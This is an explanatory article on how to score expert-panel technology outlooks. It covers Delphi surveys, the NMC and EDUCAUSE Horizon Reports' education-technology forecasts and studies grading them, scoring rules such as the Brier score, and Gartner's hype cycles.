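# How well expert-panel technology outlooks predicted what happened

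## What expert-panel technology outlooks are and how they can be scored

A technology outlook is a published list of technologies that a group of experts expects to matter, with or without dates. Governments, research firms and professional bodies have published such lists since the 1960s, and readers use them to decide what to fund, buy or learn about. Anyone checking an old list has to settle several questions first, and a 2013 forecast illustrates most of them.

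The New Media Consortium, a US association concerned with technology in education, published an annual technology outlook for universities. In the 2013 edition, its advisory board of 51 experts from 13 countries expected massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join, usually for free, to be widely adopted in higher education within twelve months (Johnson, Adams Becker and colleagues, 2013, *NMC Horizon Report*).

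Coursera's growth supports that prediction, but survey data on US institutions make it look much weaker. By November 2013 the MOOC company had gone from four partner institutions to 83 and had more than four million students, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *A Compendium of MOOC Perspectives, Research, and Resources* (2013). In the Babson Survey Research Group's annual survey of US academic leaders, charted by Bay View Analytics, the share who said their institution offered a MOOC was 2.6% in 2012, 5.0% in 2013, 8.0% in 2014 and 11.3% in 2015. It is hard to call 8% widespread. Penn Today's *The MOOC Hype Fades, in 3 Charts* gives the same survey's 2014 share as around 14%, which matches the survey only if it includes the 5.6% of institutions that were still planning a MOOC.

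### Three common forms

For the Horizon Report, an organiser convenes a board of experts, the members read and argue, and staff write up what they agree on. The 2013 board took a few weeks to choose six topics, which it sorted by time-to-adoption, the estimated number of years until a technology is in mainstream use. It put MOOCs and tablets at one year or less, games and learning analytics (the mining of student data) at two to three years, and 3D printing and wearable technology at four to five.

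Analysts' charts come from the staff of a research firm. The best known is the hype cycle of the US firm Gartner. Its analysts place each technology on a curve of rising, collapsing and recovering expectations, and mark how many years they think it will take to reach mainstream adoption.

In a Delphi survey, experts answer a questionnaire in two or more rounds, without having to meet, and see the group's earlier answers before each new round. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey invented the method in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, according to OTexts' *The Delphi method*. Japan's government has run national Delphi surveys about every five years since 1969 and published the first in 1971. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommend the technique to AI developers who want to estimate catastrophic risks.

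### How a Delphi survey works

Keeping experts apart is meant to avoid some of the ways committees go wrong. Brown's *Delphi Process* (1968) lists a dominant personality, the wish for the group's approval and reluctance to drop an opinion stated in public. Anonymous questionnaires weaken all of these, but some pressure to conform remains because everyone can see where the majority stands.

For example, in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) gave a panel on scientific breakthroughs four questionnaires, about two months apart.

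1. The opening question was broad. Each expert listed inventions that seemed both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. The organisers merged the answers into 49 items, among them reliable weather forecasts, chemical control over heredity and drugs that control personality.
2. For each item, each expert spread 100 percentage points over a row of future periods. From this the organisers worked out the year by which, in that expert's opinion, the item had a 50% chance of having happened. They then summarised the panel's years with a median (the middle answer) and two quartiles (the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way along, from earliest to latest).
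3. The organisers announced a consensus on ten items and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to say why. They picked 17 of the other 39 for another try, and reworded some of them, because they suspected that the experts had read the same words differently.
4. For items still in dispute, the panel saw the majority view along with the minority's reasons, and answered again. On personality drugs the minority had argued that research had barely begun and that a hostile public would slow it down.

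For weather forecasts, the second round gave a median of 1975 and quartiles of 1972 and 1988. So a quarter of the panel put the even-odds date before 1972, and another quarter put it after 1988. The 16 years between the quartiles measure how far the experts disagreed. That gap usually shrinks over successive rounds. For control over heredity, the quartiles went from 1982 and 2033 to 1990 and 2010, while the median moved from 1993 to 2000. The median for personality drugs went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, a large change within a few months. Gordon and Helmer suspected that the sharper wording contributed to the narrowing between quartiles.

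Early tests disagree on whether this kind of agreement makes answers more accurate. Brown describes a RAND experiment with almanac questions, whose answers the organisers could look up. A group that received feedback over four rounds reached a sharper consensus than a control group that answered twice without feedback, but its estimates were no more accurate than the control group's second answers. In another experiment she reports, students forecast 16 economic series, and those using Delphi forecast more accurately than those using ordinary methods. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, found that the spread of answers was more closely related to accuracy for short-range predictions than for almanac questions. A narrow spread therefore gives some information about accuracy, at least over short periods, but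 it is not a margin of error.

The spread also grows as the median date gets further away. Across the 1964 panels, the gap between the quartiles was on average about as long as the time from 1964 to the median date, so an item with a median of 2000 typically had quartiles of about 1988 and 2024.

A median year of this kind is an even-odds date, so if a panel's dates were exactly right, about half of its items would still arrive after them. A grader who marked every late arrival as a mistake would give that panel a score of about 50%.

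### Three things to score

A grader can check whether a predicted development happened, whether it happened on time, and whether the panel left out important developments.

Whether a forecast counts as right can depend on the scoring rule. In an invented example, a panel in 2000 forecasts a technology for 2010, and it arrives in 2014. The forecast is right under "ever realised" but wrong under "by the stated date", and it is a case of premature timing, which means forecasting a development for an earlier date than it happens. A third rule allows a tolerance window, a number of years by which a dated forecast may miss and still count as right. The forecast misses a window of three years either way (2007 to 2013) by one year, but falls within a window of five. The table adds a second technology, also forecast for 2010, which arrives in 2005.

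| Rule, for a forecast of 2010 | Arrives in 2014 | Arrives in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Ever realised | Right | Right |
| By the stated date | Wrong | Right |
| Within three years either way | Wrong | Wrong |

The "ever realised" rule is the most generous, and scores under it can rise over time but never fall, because a failed forecast can still come true later. The same panel can score 40% after ten years and 70% after thirty with no change to its forecasts. The rule also hides repeated postponement, where successive editions forecast the same development, always some years ahead. EdSurge's *New ‘Horizon Report’ Looks Back on What Past Predictions Got Wrong* (2019) reports that the 2016 Horizon Report predicted that augmented and mixed reality (digital images laid over the user's surroundings) would arrive by about 2019, and that the 2019 edition still put it four to five years away. If the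 technology ever becomes common, the rule will count both editions as right.

Scoring a panel's forecasts on timing or eventual success does not identify missed technologies, developments that became important but were not on the panel's list. To find those, a grader needs a second list of developments that did turn out to matter, compiled without reference to the panel's. This takes more work and invites more dispute, but without it a panel can score well by naming five safe things and overlooking everything else. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged this weakness in advance, writing that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover unexpected breakthroughs.

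### Partial credit, proxies and graders

Many forecasts come only partly true. The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research and industry, has 69 graded predictions, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. Its score is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits get half credit, and 67% if they get full credit, as they do when a grader reports the share "fully or partially realised". A realisation rate, the share of forecast developments later judged to have happened, therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it includes partial hits.

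It also matters who judges the predictions. The publishers of the State of AI Report grade their own, as did the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body for computing, which gave itself a B+ for 2016. The society admitted to one failure, in capability-based security. That leaves 5G mobile networks among the successes, although the society commented that adoption had obviously not taken place. Outside graders have less stake in the result but may know the field less well. Japan's organisers ask the experts in later surveys to judge the topics of earlier ones.

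Often nobody has measured what the panel forecast, so the grader uses a proxy, something countable that stands in for it. Student enrolments and the share of institutions offering a course are both proxies for the adoption of MOOCs, but they lead to opposite conclusions. Choosing the proxy afterwards gives the grader a good deal of freedom. The remedy is to write resolution criteria, which fix in advance what will count as the forecast coming true. Early panels did little of this. Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and regretted asking for a specific date for things that happen gradually.

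Even a careful score needs a comparison forecast that a reader could have made without the experts. The 1964 population panel's median forecast for the year 2000 was 5.1 billion people, 65% more than in 1963. Gordon and Helmer noted that this was well below a plain extrapolation of past growth. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the panel was about 1 billion too low. Compounding the 1963 population at 2% a year, roughly the growth rate of the time, gives about 6.4 billion, which is only about 0.3 billion too high. A comparison forecast is harder to construct for lists of technologies, but it could be as crude as "nothing on this list will be in mainstream use within a year".

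### Scoring probabilities

Right-or-wrong scoring treats a hesitant forecast and a confident one alike. Where a panel gives probabilities, a grader can use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, with 1 for "happened" and 0 for "did not":

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to item i and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Suppose a panel gives three developments chances of 80%, 60% and 30%, and only the first happens. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, which average about 0.16. A bolder panel that said 100%, 100% and 0% would have squared gaps of 0, 1 and 0, and a score of 0.33. Both panels leaned the right way on two of the three items, but the bolder one scored worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% to everything.

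Because the error is squared, forecasters also gain nothing by exaggerating or hedging. A forecaster who believes the chance is p but announces q can expect a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

Most technology outlooks cannot be scored in this way, because a forecast such as "two to three years" doesn't include a probability. A median year from a Delphi survey helps little, because if it is read as a 50% chance by that date, it scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens by then. Three of the 1964 panels also gave years by which they were 90% confident an event would happen, and those forecasts can be tested. On average, those years were 1.8 times as far in the future as the ones they gave even odds.

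### The objection that foresight is not prediction

Some of the people who run these exercises think that scoring them misses the point. Johnson and colleagues wrote that the Horizon Report "is not a predictive tool". The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies (CIFS) says the aim of foresight is "never to predict the future". OECD OPSI's *Futures and foresight* gives as a reason that predictions project the future in a straight line, which volatile conditions do not follow. The UK Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) lists benefits including building consensus, mobilising people to act and making plans that can adapt.

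Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, makes the strongest argument of this kind. Cuhls, a German researcher who has worked on Japan's surveys, calls direct evaluation of the "prediction" nonsense because the surveys exist partly to change what happens. If a government reads a forecast, reconsiders and stops funding the technology, a grader records a miss even though the survey did its job. Influence can also produce hits. For example, because of the Delphi results, Japanese ministries signalled to companies in 1972 that they should bet on the fax machine.

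This fully excuses exercises without dates, but it excuses dated forecasts less well. In the Delphi procedure of the Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), for instance, experts name issues and score them for importance and urgency without giving any dates. For dated forecasts, Gordon and Helmer had already considered the worry that publishing a probability changes it. Let f(x) be the chance of an event once someone has announced the chance as x. If f rises or falls smoothly, there is at least one value for which f(x) = x, and a forecaster who announces that value is still right after everyone has read it. A forecast can therefore influence events and still be accurate, though its influence makes some misses hard to interpret. A grader can partly address this by listing separately the items that somebody deliberately dropped.

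The other aims are no easier to check. The Futures Toolkit warns that it will be hard to prove afterwards that a good outcome came from the futures work.

Readers do use the dates. The Horizon Report offered to help education leaders understand when technologies "are likely to enter mainstream use", and EDUCAUSE Review told its readers that MOOCs were expected in widespread use by 2014. Grussendorf (2018), in *A critical assessment of the NMC Horizon reports project*, describes the panels as predicting and notes that their reports are popular among learning technologists. Hack Education's *A Horizon Report History* (2018) collected the old lists because, without them, each new list mostly encourages the belief that everything is changing and that purchasing should follow. A university that budgets for a technology because a panel put it one year away is relying on a forecast, whatever the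 panel intended. It needs to know how often earlier items in the one-year band arrived within the year, and how late the others were. A realisation rate under the "ever realised" rule measures neither.

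## The Horizon Reports on education technology

Between 2004 and 2019, the Horizon Report's panels sorted 96 technologies, six in each annual edition, into bands by when they expected higher education to adopt them. Researchers have since scored some of these forecasts by how much research was published about each technology, not by when universities adopted it. On that measure, the panels got roughly two technologies in five right, and some of those were late.

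### How the panels worked

According to Grussendorf, a group of hardware makers, software developers and publishers, including Apple and Adobe, founded the New Media Consortium (NMC) in 1993 because they needed universities to accept their multimedia products. The Horizon Project began in 2002, according to the NMC's *2011 Horizon Report* (2011), and the first report came out in 2004. Editions followed for schools (labelled K-12, for kindergarten to twelfth grade) in 2009, museums in 2010 and libraries in 2014 (AACE's *Que sera, sera?*, 2015).

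The panel members were volunteers, and about a third of them were new each year. They discussed candidates on a public wiki and voted until six technologies remained, two for each time-to-adoption band. eSchool News (2015) reported that cloud computing, learning analytics and visual data analysis narrowly missed that year's list. A technology could therefore drop out of an edition because it lost a close vote, and readers of the final list could not tell whether that had happened or the panel had judged the technology a success or a failure.

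The predicted dates also depended on who was voting. The New Media Consortium's *Technology Outlook for UK Tertiary Education 2011-2016* (2011) lists the choices of three panels side by side, and they gave different dates for augmented reality and learning analytics. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the sectors the panels had in mind.

Companies that sold to education had ties to the project. The New Media Consortium's *The NMC Horizon Report* (2011) acknowledges that a grant from HP paid for that year's schools edition. Grussendorf cites the distance-education scholar John Baggaley's observation that NMC membership gave access to the panel, and that the corporate members included Adobe, Apple and Pearson. Samantha Becker, who directed the project, told Grussendorf that NMC staff never selected the topics and that an outside panel chose them after months of discussion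 and voting. These accounts are compatible, and nobody has shown that a vendor's vote biased the list.

Becker counted at least three million downloads of the higher-education Horizon Reports between 2014 and 2017. Grussendorf also surveyed learning technologists and IT staff, almost all in the UK. Of the 64 who answered most of her questions, 30 said the reports influenced their decisions about adopting particular technologies, 18 said they did not and 16 were unsure. She warns that the sample is not representative.

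In December 2017 the NMC closed without warning. EDUCAUSE, a US association for information technology in higher education, bought the rights and has published the higher-education edition since 2018. The schools edition ended, and the Consortium for School Networking, another US association, now publishes a replacement.

### Two scores, 37% and 41%

Martin, Diaz and colleagues (2011) made the first systematic check of the reports in *New technology trends in education*, which covered the editions from 2004 to 2010. They first tried market data, but education buys too little for its purchases to show up in wider sales. Using publications instead, they found that 37% of the panels' technologies had arrived on time or slightly late. A study published online in 2021 applied the same method to the schools editions of 2011 to 2017 and found that 41% had.

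The first study was almost certainly not about K-12, although the later researchers treat it that way. Its list includes grassroots video, collaboration webs and social operating systems, which Puentedura's (2012) grid of every 2004–2012 forecast in *The Horizon Report* classes as higher-education topics, and there was no K-12 edition before 2009. The two figures therefore almost certainly come from different series, so the rise from 37% to 41% can't be used to judge whether panels improved.

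The 2021 study worked as follows.

1. The researchers recorded all 42 forecasts, six from each of seven editions.
2. They sorted 30 of them into six clusters by type of technology and left the other 12 in a mixed group.
3. For each year from 2011 to 2018, they counted the papers in Google Scholar that had the technology's name in the title together with "learning" or "education".
4. They multiplied each count by a weight, to allow for changes in the total number of education papers. The weight is the average yearly total divided by that year's total.
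5. They compared the weighted counts with the forecasts and classed each technology as accurate, delayed, underestimated or overestimated.

For example, Google Scholar returned 92,800 education papers for 2018, compared with a yearly average of about 155,200, so the weight for 2018 is 1.67. The weight raises that year's count of papers on mobile technology from 2,058 to 3,442.

| Cluster | Forecasts | Papers, 2011 | Papers, 2018 | Weighted, 2011 | Weighted, 2018 |
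|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile (phones, tablets, apps, wearables) | 9 | 1,549 | 2,058 | 1,279 | 3,442 |
| Maker (3D printing, robotics, workshops) | 7 | 246 | 496 | 203 | 830 |
| Analytics | 5 | 101 | 564 | 83 | 943 |
| Simulation (virtual and augmented reality) | 4 | 303 | 828 | 250 | 1,385 |
| Games | 3 | 1,428 | 1,800 | 1,179 | 3,011 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2 | 103 | 488 | 85 | 816 |
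| Other | 12 | 1,651 | 2,032 | 1,363 | 3,399 |

Mobile technology was the panels' clear success: they forecast it more often than anything else, and it produced the most papers. Maker technology ranked second in forecasts but fifth of the six named clusters in papers. Within it, the panels favoured 3D printing and makerspaces (shared workshops where students build things), but robotics, which received two of the seven forecasts, accounted for most of the growth. The researchers concluded that the panels had overstated maker technology as a whole and understated robotics.

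Analytics appeared in five forecasts but never in the one-year band. Similarly, most forecasts for games put them two to three years away, whatever year the forecast was made. The researchers attributed this to classrooms adopting the technologies more slowly than the panels had expected.

Online learning comes closest to being a technology the panels missed. They named it once, in 2016, yet it made up 84% of the papers in the mixed group in 2018, or about 1,700 papers. The whole games cluster had only slightly more.

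The headline percentages are shares of technologies, although the researchers refer to predictions. No whole number of forecasts out of 42 rounds to 41%, but nine out of 22 does, and the study classifies exactly 22 distinct technologies, nine of them as accurate or delayed. Likewise, 37% matches seven of the 19 technologies it lists for Martin and colleagues. Each technology therefore counts once, whether the panels forecast it year after year, as with mobile technology, or only once, as with digital badges, which they got wrong.

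The panels overestimated ten of the other 13 technologies in the 2021 study, including 3D printing, makerspaces and digital badges. They underestimated apps, game-based learning and online learning. Those three did become important, so counting them as hits under the "ever realised" rule would raise the score from 41% to 55%.

### How far to trust the counts

These results depend heavily on the weighting. Google Scholar's total for education papers fell from 188,000 in 2011 to 92,800 in 2018, so the weights roughly doubled, and a technology with a flat paper count appears to double too. Education researchers probably did not halve their output. The weighting is a fair correction if Google Scholar indexed less of the recent literature on every topic equally, but if its totals are poor estimates, the weighting creates growth that did not happen.

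The researchers found that the panels "grossly underestimated" games, because interest kept growing after the schools editions dropped them in 2015. This finding depends entirely on the weighting. The raw count of papers rose about 1%, from 1,778 in 2015 to 1,800 in 2018, while the weighted count rose 75%.

The published growth rates are also too high, because they express the 2018 count as a percentage of the 2011 count. The "269% increase" for mobile technology was actually 169%.

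A more basic problem is that papers increased in all seven groups, with or without weights, so an increase cannot separate good forecasts from bad ones. The researchers had to judge by finer signs, such as a cluster's rank or the year its growth sped up, and they set no threshold in advance. They also took their search terms from the reports, so the study could not identify technologies that every panel had missed.

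The forecasts may also have caused some of the papers. Grussendorf read about 40 articles in the *British Journal of Educational Technology* that cited Horizon Reports, and found that most used them as neutral evidence for a project's relevance. Two of her examples are papers on gesture-based computing (controlling a computer by moving the hands or body) that rely on the 2011 edition, which had placed the technology four to five years away. If a forecast helps researchers justify a project, the number of papers will rise whether or not any classroom changes.

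Research also seems to influence the Horizon Reports. *Identification and evaluation of educational technology trends from 2004 to 2022* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 of the reports with 1,562 education articles in one journal, *Computers in Human Behavior*. The journal was publishing on learning analytics in 2004, seven years before a panel first named it. The number of articles on apps jumped in 2005, three years before a panel first forecast them. Panels that read the research will tend to name what researchers already study, so anyone who grades the forecasts by counting papers will find that the two agree.

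Product launches may drive both the panels' choices and the number of papers on a technology. A 2021 study noted that 3D printers and virtual reality headsets reached consumers the same year the panels added them, and that papers on them became more common over the next two years.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of a technology's use once it becomes ordinary. In Liu and colleagues' journal, articles on mobile devices declined significantly between 2004 and 2022, and those on apps declined even more clearly, although phones had spread almost everywhere by then. Researchers tend to write about what is new. The same journal had no articles on 3D printing, which the panels had named five times, and one on makerspaces, which they had named six times. These low counts are weak evidence against the panels, because a journal about psychology and computers may never have been likely to publish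 much on either topic.

There are other reasons to be cautious about some of Liu and colleagues' conclusions. They report an "immediate influence" of AI technology, but their AI cluster includes social networks and learning analytics. The weight they print for 2022 is the same as the one for 2014 and about a quarter of what their own formula gives.

In *Analysis of New Technology Trends in Education* (2018), Martin, Lopez-Martin and colleagues checked the higher-education reports of 2010 to 2015 against Google Scholar, Web of Science (a database of journal articles) and Google Trends, which records how often people search for a term. They used Google Trends to get closer to public interest, but the search data was uninformative once they had narrowed it to education.

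*Implications and Challenges of Technology Adoption in Education* (Shehata, Tlili and colleagues, 2024) covered 20 years of the reports. It found that ubiquitous learning, augmented and virtual reality, and mobile learning were among the most frequent trends, and that resistance to digital change was a lasting obstacle. The analysis measures what panels paid attention to, and a topic can come up often either because it succeeded or because its adoption was repeatedly delayed.

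### The same technologies, edition after edition

The later editions also provide a check on earlier forecasts that needs no publication data. If a panel still puts a technology two years away, it judges that the technology has not yet arrived, so any earlier forecast whose date has passed was premature by that judgement. The table follows six technologies through the higher-education editions, using Puentedura's grid up to 2012 and summaries of the editions after that. It is incomplete for the later years.

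| Technology | Two to three or four to five years away | One year or less away |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones, tablets, mobile learning | 2–3 years in 2006, 2007, 2008 | 2009 to 2013, 2017, 2019 |
| Educational games | 2–3 years in 2005, 2006; 4–5 in 2007; 2–3 in 2011 to 2014 | Never |
| Augmented or mixed reality | 4–5 years in 2005, 2006; 2–3 in 2010, 2011, 2016, 2019 | Never |
| Gesture-based computing | 4–5 years in 2010, 2011, 2012 | Never |
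| Internet of Things | 4–5 years in 2012, 2015; 2–3 in 2017 | Never |
| Learning analytics | 4–5 years in 2011; 2–3 in 2012, 2013 | 2019 |

The Horizon panels repeatedly postponed the expected adoption of augmented reality. The 2005 panel expected it in 2009 or 2010, and the 2019 panel expected it in 2021 or 2022, so the date moved back 12 years over 14 years. (EdSurge reported that the 2019 edition put mixed reality four to five years away, but EDUCAUSE's *2019 Horizon Report* (2019) lists it at two to three years.) The date for games moved back nine years over nine years, from 2007 or 2008 in the 2005 edition to 2016 or 2017 in the 2014 edition.

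Counting papers hides this. The 2021 researchers judged that the schools panels had been right or nearly right about augmented reality, because papers on it increased after the 2012 forecast.

The forecasts for mobile technology are harder to judge. The 2009 panel put mobile devices a year away, and the 2019 panel seems to contradict it by saying the same of mobile learning. The meaning probably changed from students having phones, which had clearly happened by 2019, to teachers building courses around them. Readers who bought tablets because of the 2012 edition would have wanted to know which meaning its panel intended.

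The Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and network connections) moved in the right direction, but slowly. HSLS, the University of Pittsburgh's health sciences library system, pointed out that in 2009 two related ideas, smart objects and semantic-aware applications, were already forecast to be four to five years away.

### The critics and EDUCAUSE's reply

Comparisons like these were hard to make until outsiders collected the forecasts. Audrey Watters, who writes Hack Education, copied them into a machine-readable format for both the higher-education and the schools series. Her main complaint was that the NMC did not go back to its earlier lists. In 2017 the NMC did print a chart of some past topics, and Watters used it to ask whether universities had adopted or rejected five that had just disappeared, including learning analytics and robotics. She found little in the report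 to answer this. She suspected that panels felt obliged to pick something new each year.

In 2015, Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, reviewed six years of the reports' lists. He credited the panels with one major success, learning analytics. He classed games, augmented reality and gesture-based computing as failures, and MOOCs, makerspaces and flipped classrooms (where students watch the lecture at home) as fads. He called electronic books, open content and mobile devices last-minute predictions of things that had already happened. He thought the method "sways in the breeze" of press coverage and marketing.

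That is a harsher score than the 41% from the schools editions, but Downes was scoring whether a technology had taken hold, and he gave no credit for naming what was already common. His criteria are also informal, and MOOCs and flipped classrooms were too recent in 2015 to judge conclusively. His point about late predictions is strong, though, because a one-year forecast for something most students already own will nearly always come true, and readers learn very little from it.

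Downes had earlier called the report a publicity tracker. Grussendorf thinks this is slightly unfair, since a panel can only name technologies it has heard of. She worries that the reports themselves generate publicity, because naming a technology in an influential list amounts to recommending it. She also objects that Delphi procedures remove minority views, which would probably include those of a German academic on a mostly American panel.

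EDUCAUSE first replied with "Fail or Scale", a section of the 2019 edition with three essays on games, augmented and mixed reality, and adaptive learning (software that adjusts to each student). EDUCAUSE asked people who had sat on the earlier panels or knew the history to look back at forecasts at least four years old.

In his essay on games, the education futurist Bryan Alexander gives reasons for the failure. University IT budgets fell after the 2008 financial crisis. A game also tends to suit only one course, so lecturers have to find, test and introduce games class by class. His example is a simulation of Israeli-Palestinian politics, which fits a political science course and little else.

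Susan Grajek, an EDUCAUSE vice president, told EdSurge that the section was a response to an old complaint that the report was too enthusiastic about technology. She said people objected that something the panel had expected in four or five years still hadn't arrived. She also wanted less emphasis on prediction, and described every present choice as "an implicit bet on the future".

"Fail or Scale" is an improvement on never looking back, but it covers only three themes, which EDUCAUSE chose from the 72 technology forecasts in the 2004 to 2015 editions. Two of the three were well-known disappointments, which suggests candour, but a selection like this can't show how often the panels were right.

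EDUCAUSE dropped the time-to-adoption bands in the 2020 edition, which had 15 trends under five headings (social, technological, economic, higher education and political). Campus Technology's *15 Trends Shaping the Future of Higher Education* (2020) reports that EDUCAUSE cited criticism of its prediction record, such as the Hack Education piece "The Horizon Never Moves", and described the change as the first major revision of the report's method.

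Editions up to 2025 did not bring back the dates. The 2024 edition (EDUCAUSE, 2024) had 58 panelists, compared with 98 in 2019. They chose broad trends, then six technologies and practices that "will have a significant impact" on teaching. The report ends with scenarios of possible futures.

EDUCAUSE's 2020 decision to drop the time bands made the forecasts harder to check, though there is a reasonable case for it. The old bands were often wrong, and readers may be better off without them. AACE also argued in 2015 that the report's strength was in prompting discussion about the future, and that counting correct predictions overlooks its effect on planning. But the bands were the only part of the forecast that could be shown wrong by a known date. Without them, a claim that a technology will have a significant impact can be shown wrong only in the very long run, and planners have to guess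 the timing themselves.

### Artificial intelligence, four to five years away in 2017

The best-known apparent success comes from the last years in which the reports dated their forecasts. The 2017 higher-education edition, published that February, put artificial intelligence four to five years away, or between early 2021 and early 2022. It gave the same timeframe for natural user interfaces, which people control by speech, touch or gesture (Grussendorf (2017), in *NMC Horizon Report 2017*, lists all six technologies). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, months after that period ended.

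The forecast is right under the "ever realised" rule but wrong by its stated date. It missed by about nine months if the release itself counts as adoption, and by more if mainstream use came later. The release was just in time if the band means the calendar years 2021 and 2022, and it falls well within a three-year tolerance window. Judged by publication counts, the schools panels' AI forecast had already succeeded by 2018, years before it was due, because papers on AI had more than tripled since 2016.

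The panel also repeated its forecast in 2019, when it put AI two to three years away, which again gives 2021 or 2022. No other technology in the table above kept its date so steadily. On timing alone, this is a good forecast and one of the best in the series.

The Horizon Reports' coverage of AI is less impressive as a forecast of what happened. Grussendorf summed up the 2017 entry as "intuitive computer tutors". That year's schools edition stressed software that would take over administrative work such as grading. The uses that Campus Technology quotes from the 2020 report are feedback on student work, virtual teaching assistants, translation, and help for students with impaired sight or hearing. None of these is a program that writes a student's essay, which was the first thing universities had to deal with, so a university that had prepared for AI tutors by 2022 would not have been ready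 for it.

"Artificial intelligence" was also broad enough that several other developments could have fulfilled the forecast. The 2016 schools panel noted that students were already using AI in Siri and Google Search without noticing, so a lenient grader could have marked the technology as adopted before the forecast was made. The schools editions began to list AI in 2016, the year Google's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, so anyone following the news might have named it too.

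How accurate the panels' forecasts look depends on whether ChatGPT counts as a virtual assistant or as artificial intelligence, which the panels did not specify in advance. DERN's *Technology outlook for STEM education 2013-2018*, a summary on an Australian education research site, reports that a 2013 NMC panel put machine learning and virtual assistants four to five years away, in 2017 or 2018. The 2019 higher-education panel again put virtual assistants four to five years away, in 2023 or 2024. If ChatGPT counts as a virtual assistant, the 2013 panel's forecast was about five years early and the 2019 panel's was slightly late. If it counts as artificial intelligence, the 2017 panel was nearly right.

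The reports turned to AI soon after ChatGPT's release. According to the text quoted by Learning Ecosystems, the 2024 panel voted on five kinds of trend, and EDUCAUSE added a separate list of "honorary trends" about AI. Most of the key technologies and practices in the 2025 edition involve AI. Neither edition gives a year by which the developments it describes should happen.

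## Gartner's hype cycles

Gartner still gives dates for its forecasts, as the Horizon Reports did until 2020. Its analyst Jackie Fenn introduced the hype cycle in 1995 as a comment on how people respond to new technology, and the firm has since built it into a large product line. In 2005 more than 300 analysts rated over 1,600 technologies and trends on 68 charts, according to Out-Law News, a legal news site. In 2025 Gartner advertised more than 130 charts on its page for *The 2025 Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Goes Beyond GenAI*. The best known is the annual chart for emerging technologies, which covers every field.

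### Five stages and a date

Technologies move from left to right along each chart's curve of expectations, through five stages. Two Gartner analysts described the stages in the firm's own guide, *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003).

| Stage | What happens | Share of the target audience using it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough or public demonstration attracts publicity; there are prototypes but usually no products | None or almost none |
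| Peak of inflated expectations | Press coverage and the number of vendors grow; the first products are expensive and need a lot of customising | Almost none |
| Trough of disillusionment | Early trials fail in public, the press turns negative and then loses interest, and vendors merge or close | Under 5% |
| Slope of enlightenment | Better products arrive and companies learn where the technology is useful | From under 5% to about 30% |
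| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption begins | About 30% and rising |

Publicity produces the first hump. Improving products and growing adoption produce the later climb.

Each dot on the chart represents two forecasts about a technology. The first is that the technology is following a typical path, so a technology now at the peak will fall and later recover. Linden and Fenn wrote that the chart leads readers to expect that most technologies "will inevitably progress" through overenthusiasm and disillusionment. The second is how long the analysts think the technology needs to reach the plateau, shown by the dot's colour or shape: less than two years, two to five, five to ten, or more than ten. A separate symbol marks technologies that they expect to become obsolete before reaching it.

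According to the guide, "normal" technologies generally take five to eight years to complete the cycle, "fast-track" ones two to four years, and "long-fuse" ones a decade or two.

Gartner's 30% threshold defines mainstream use more precisely than the Horizon panels ever did, but it is still loose because it is a percentage of a target audience that can change. Linden and Fenn say that a technology's audience may shrink until it succeeds only in niche uses. A product that fails with office workers in general could therefore still reach 30% of radiologists, for example, and a grader would have to decide whether that was the technology Gartner had forecast.

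### Who places the technologies

Gartner's own analysts agree on where to place each technology on the curve, without a vote by an outside panel. Unlike the quartiles of a Delphi survey, the charts don't show how much the analysts disagreed.

Gartner does use evidence to place technologies on the curve. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* lists stock market activity, citations in the media and enquiries from Gartner's clients. Gartner mentions research, surveys, and conversations with suppliers and clients. But according to Linden and Fenn, hype counts for more than maturity in the early stages, and maturity matters more later on. So a position near the peak mostly describes current publicity, and is a forecast only if the reader assumes that the technology will follow the rest of the curve.

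The height of the curve is hard to check too. The 2003 guide labelled the vertical axis "visibility", and Gartner now says it measures expectations. Each technology has its own scale, so mesh networks at their peak might get less attention than web services in their trough. The same technology can also appear at different points on different charts. In 2003 speech recognition was on the slope for call centres and in the trough for desktop computers. The separate placements are reasonable, but anyone grading "speech recognition" has to choose between them.

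The 2003 guide's description of the chart as "a consensus assessment of hype and maturity" seems closer to what the analysts do than Gartner's current description, "an objective map". Client enquiries, for instance, partly reflect what clients have read in earlier charts.

The curve did not come from measurements. Linden and Fenn acknowledge that Howard Fosdick, among others, had already observed that hype comes before maturity. According to the technology critic David Gerard, Fosdick made the point in a passing article in a small magazine and admits he never quantified it.

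### A path with many exceptions

Linden and Fenn also describe technologies that do not follow the path:

- Fast-track technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough.
- "Phoenix" technologies, such as intelligent agents, go round between enthusiasm and disappointment again and again.
- "Ghost" technologies work, but too few people want them, and they stay in the trough for a long time.
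- Some technologies become extinct before the plateau, usually because a competitor replaces them.
- Others split into several technologies, merge, or disappear inside other products.

These observations are sensible and make the guide more realistic than the picture. They also make the model very hard to refute, because the guide names almost every path a technology could take. The only claim left to test is how often technologies follow the typical path, and the guide gives no figure for that beyond "most".

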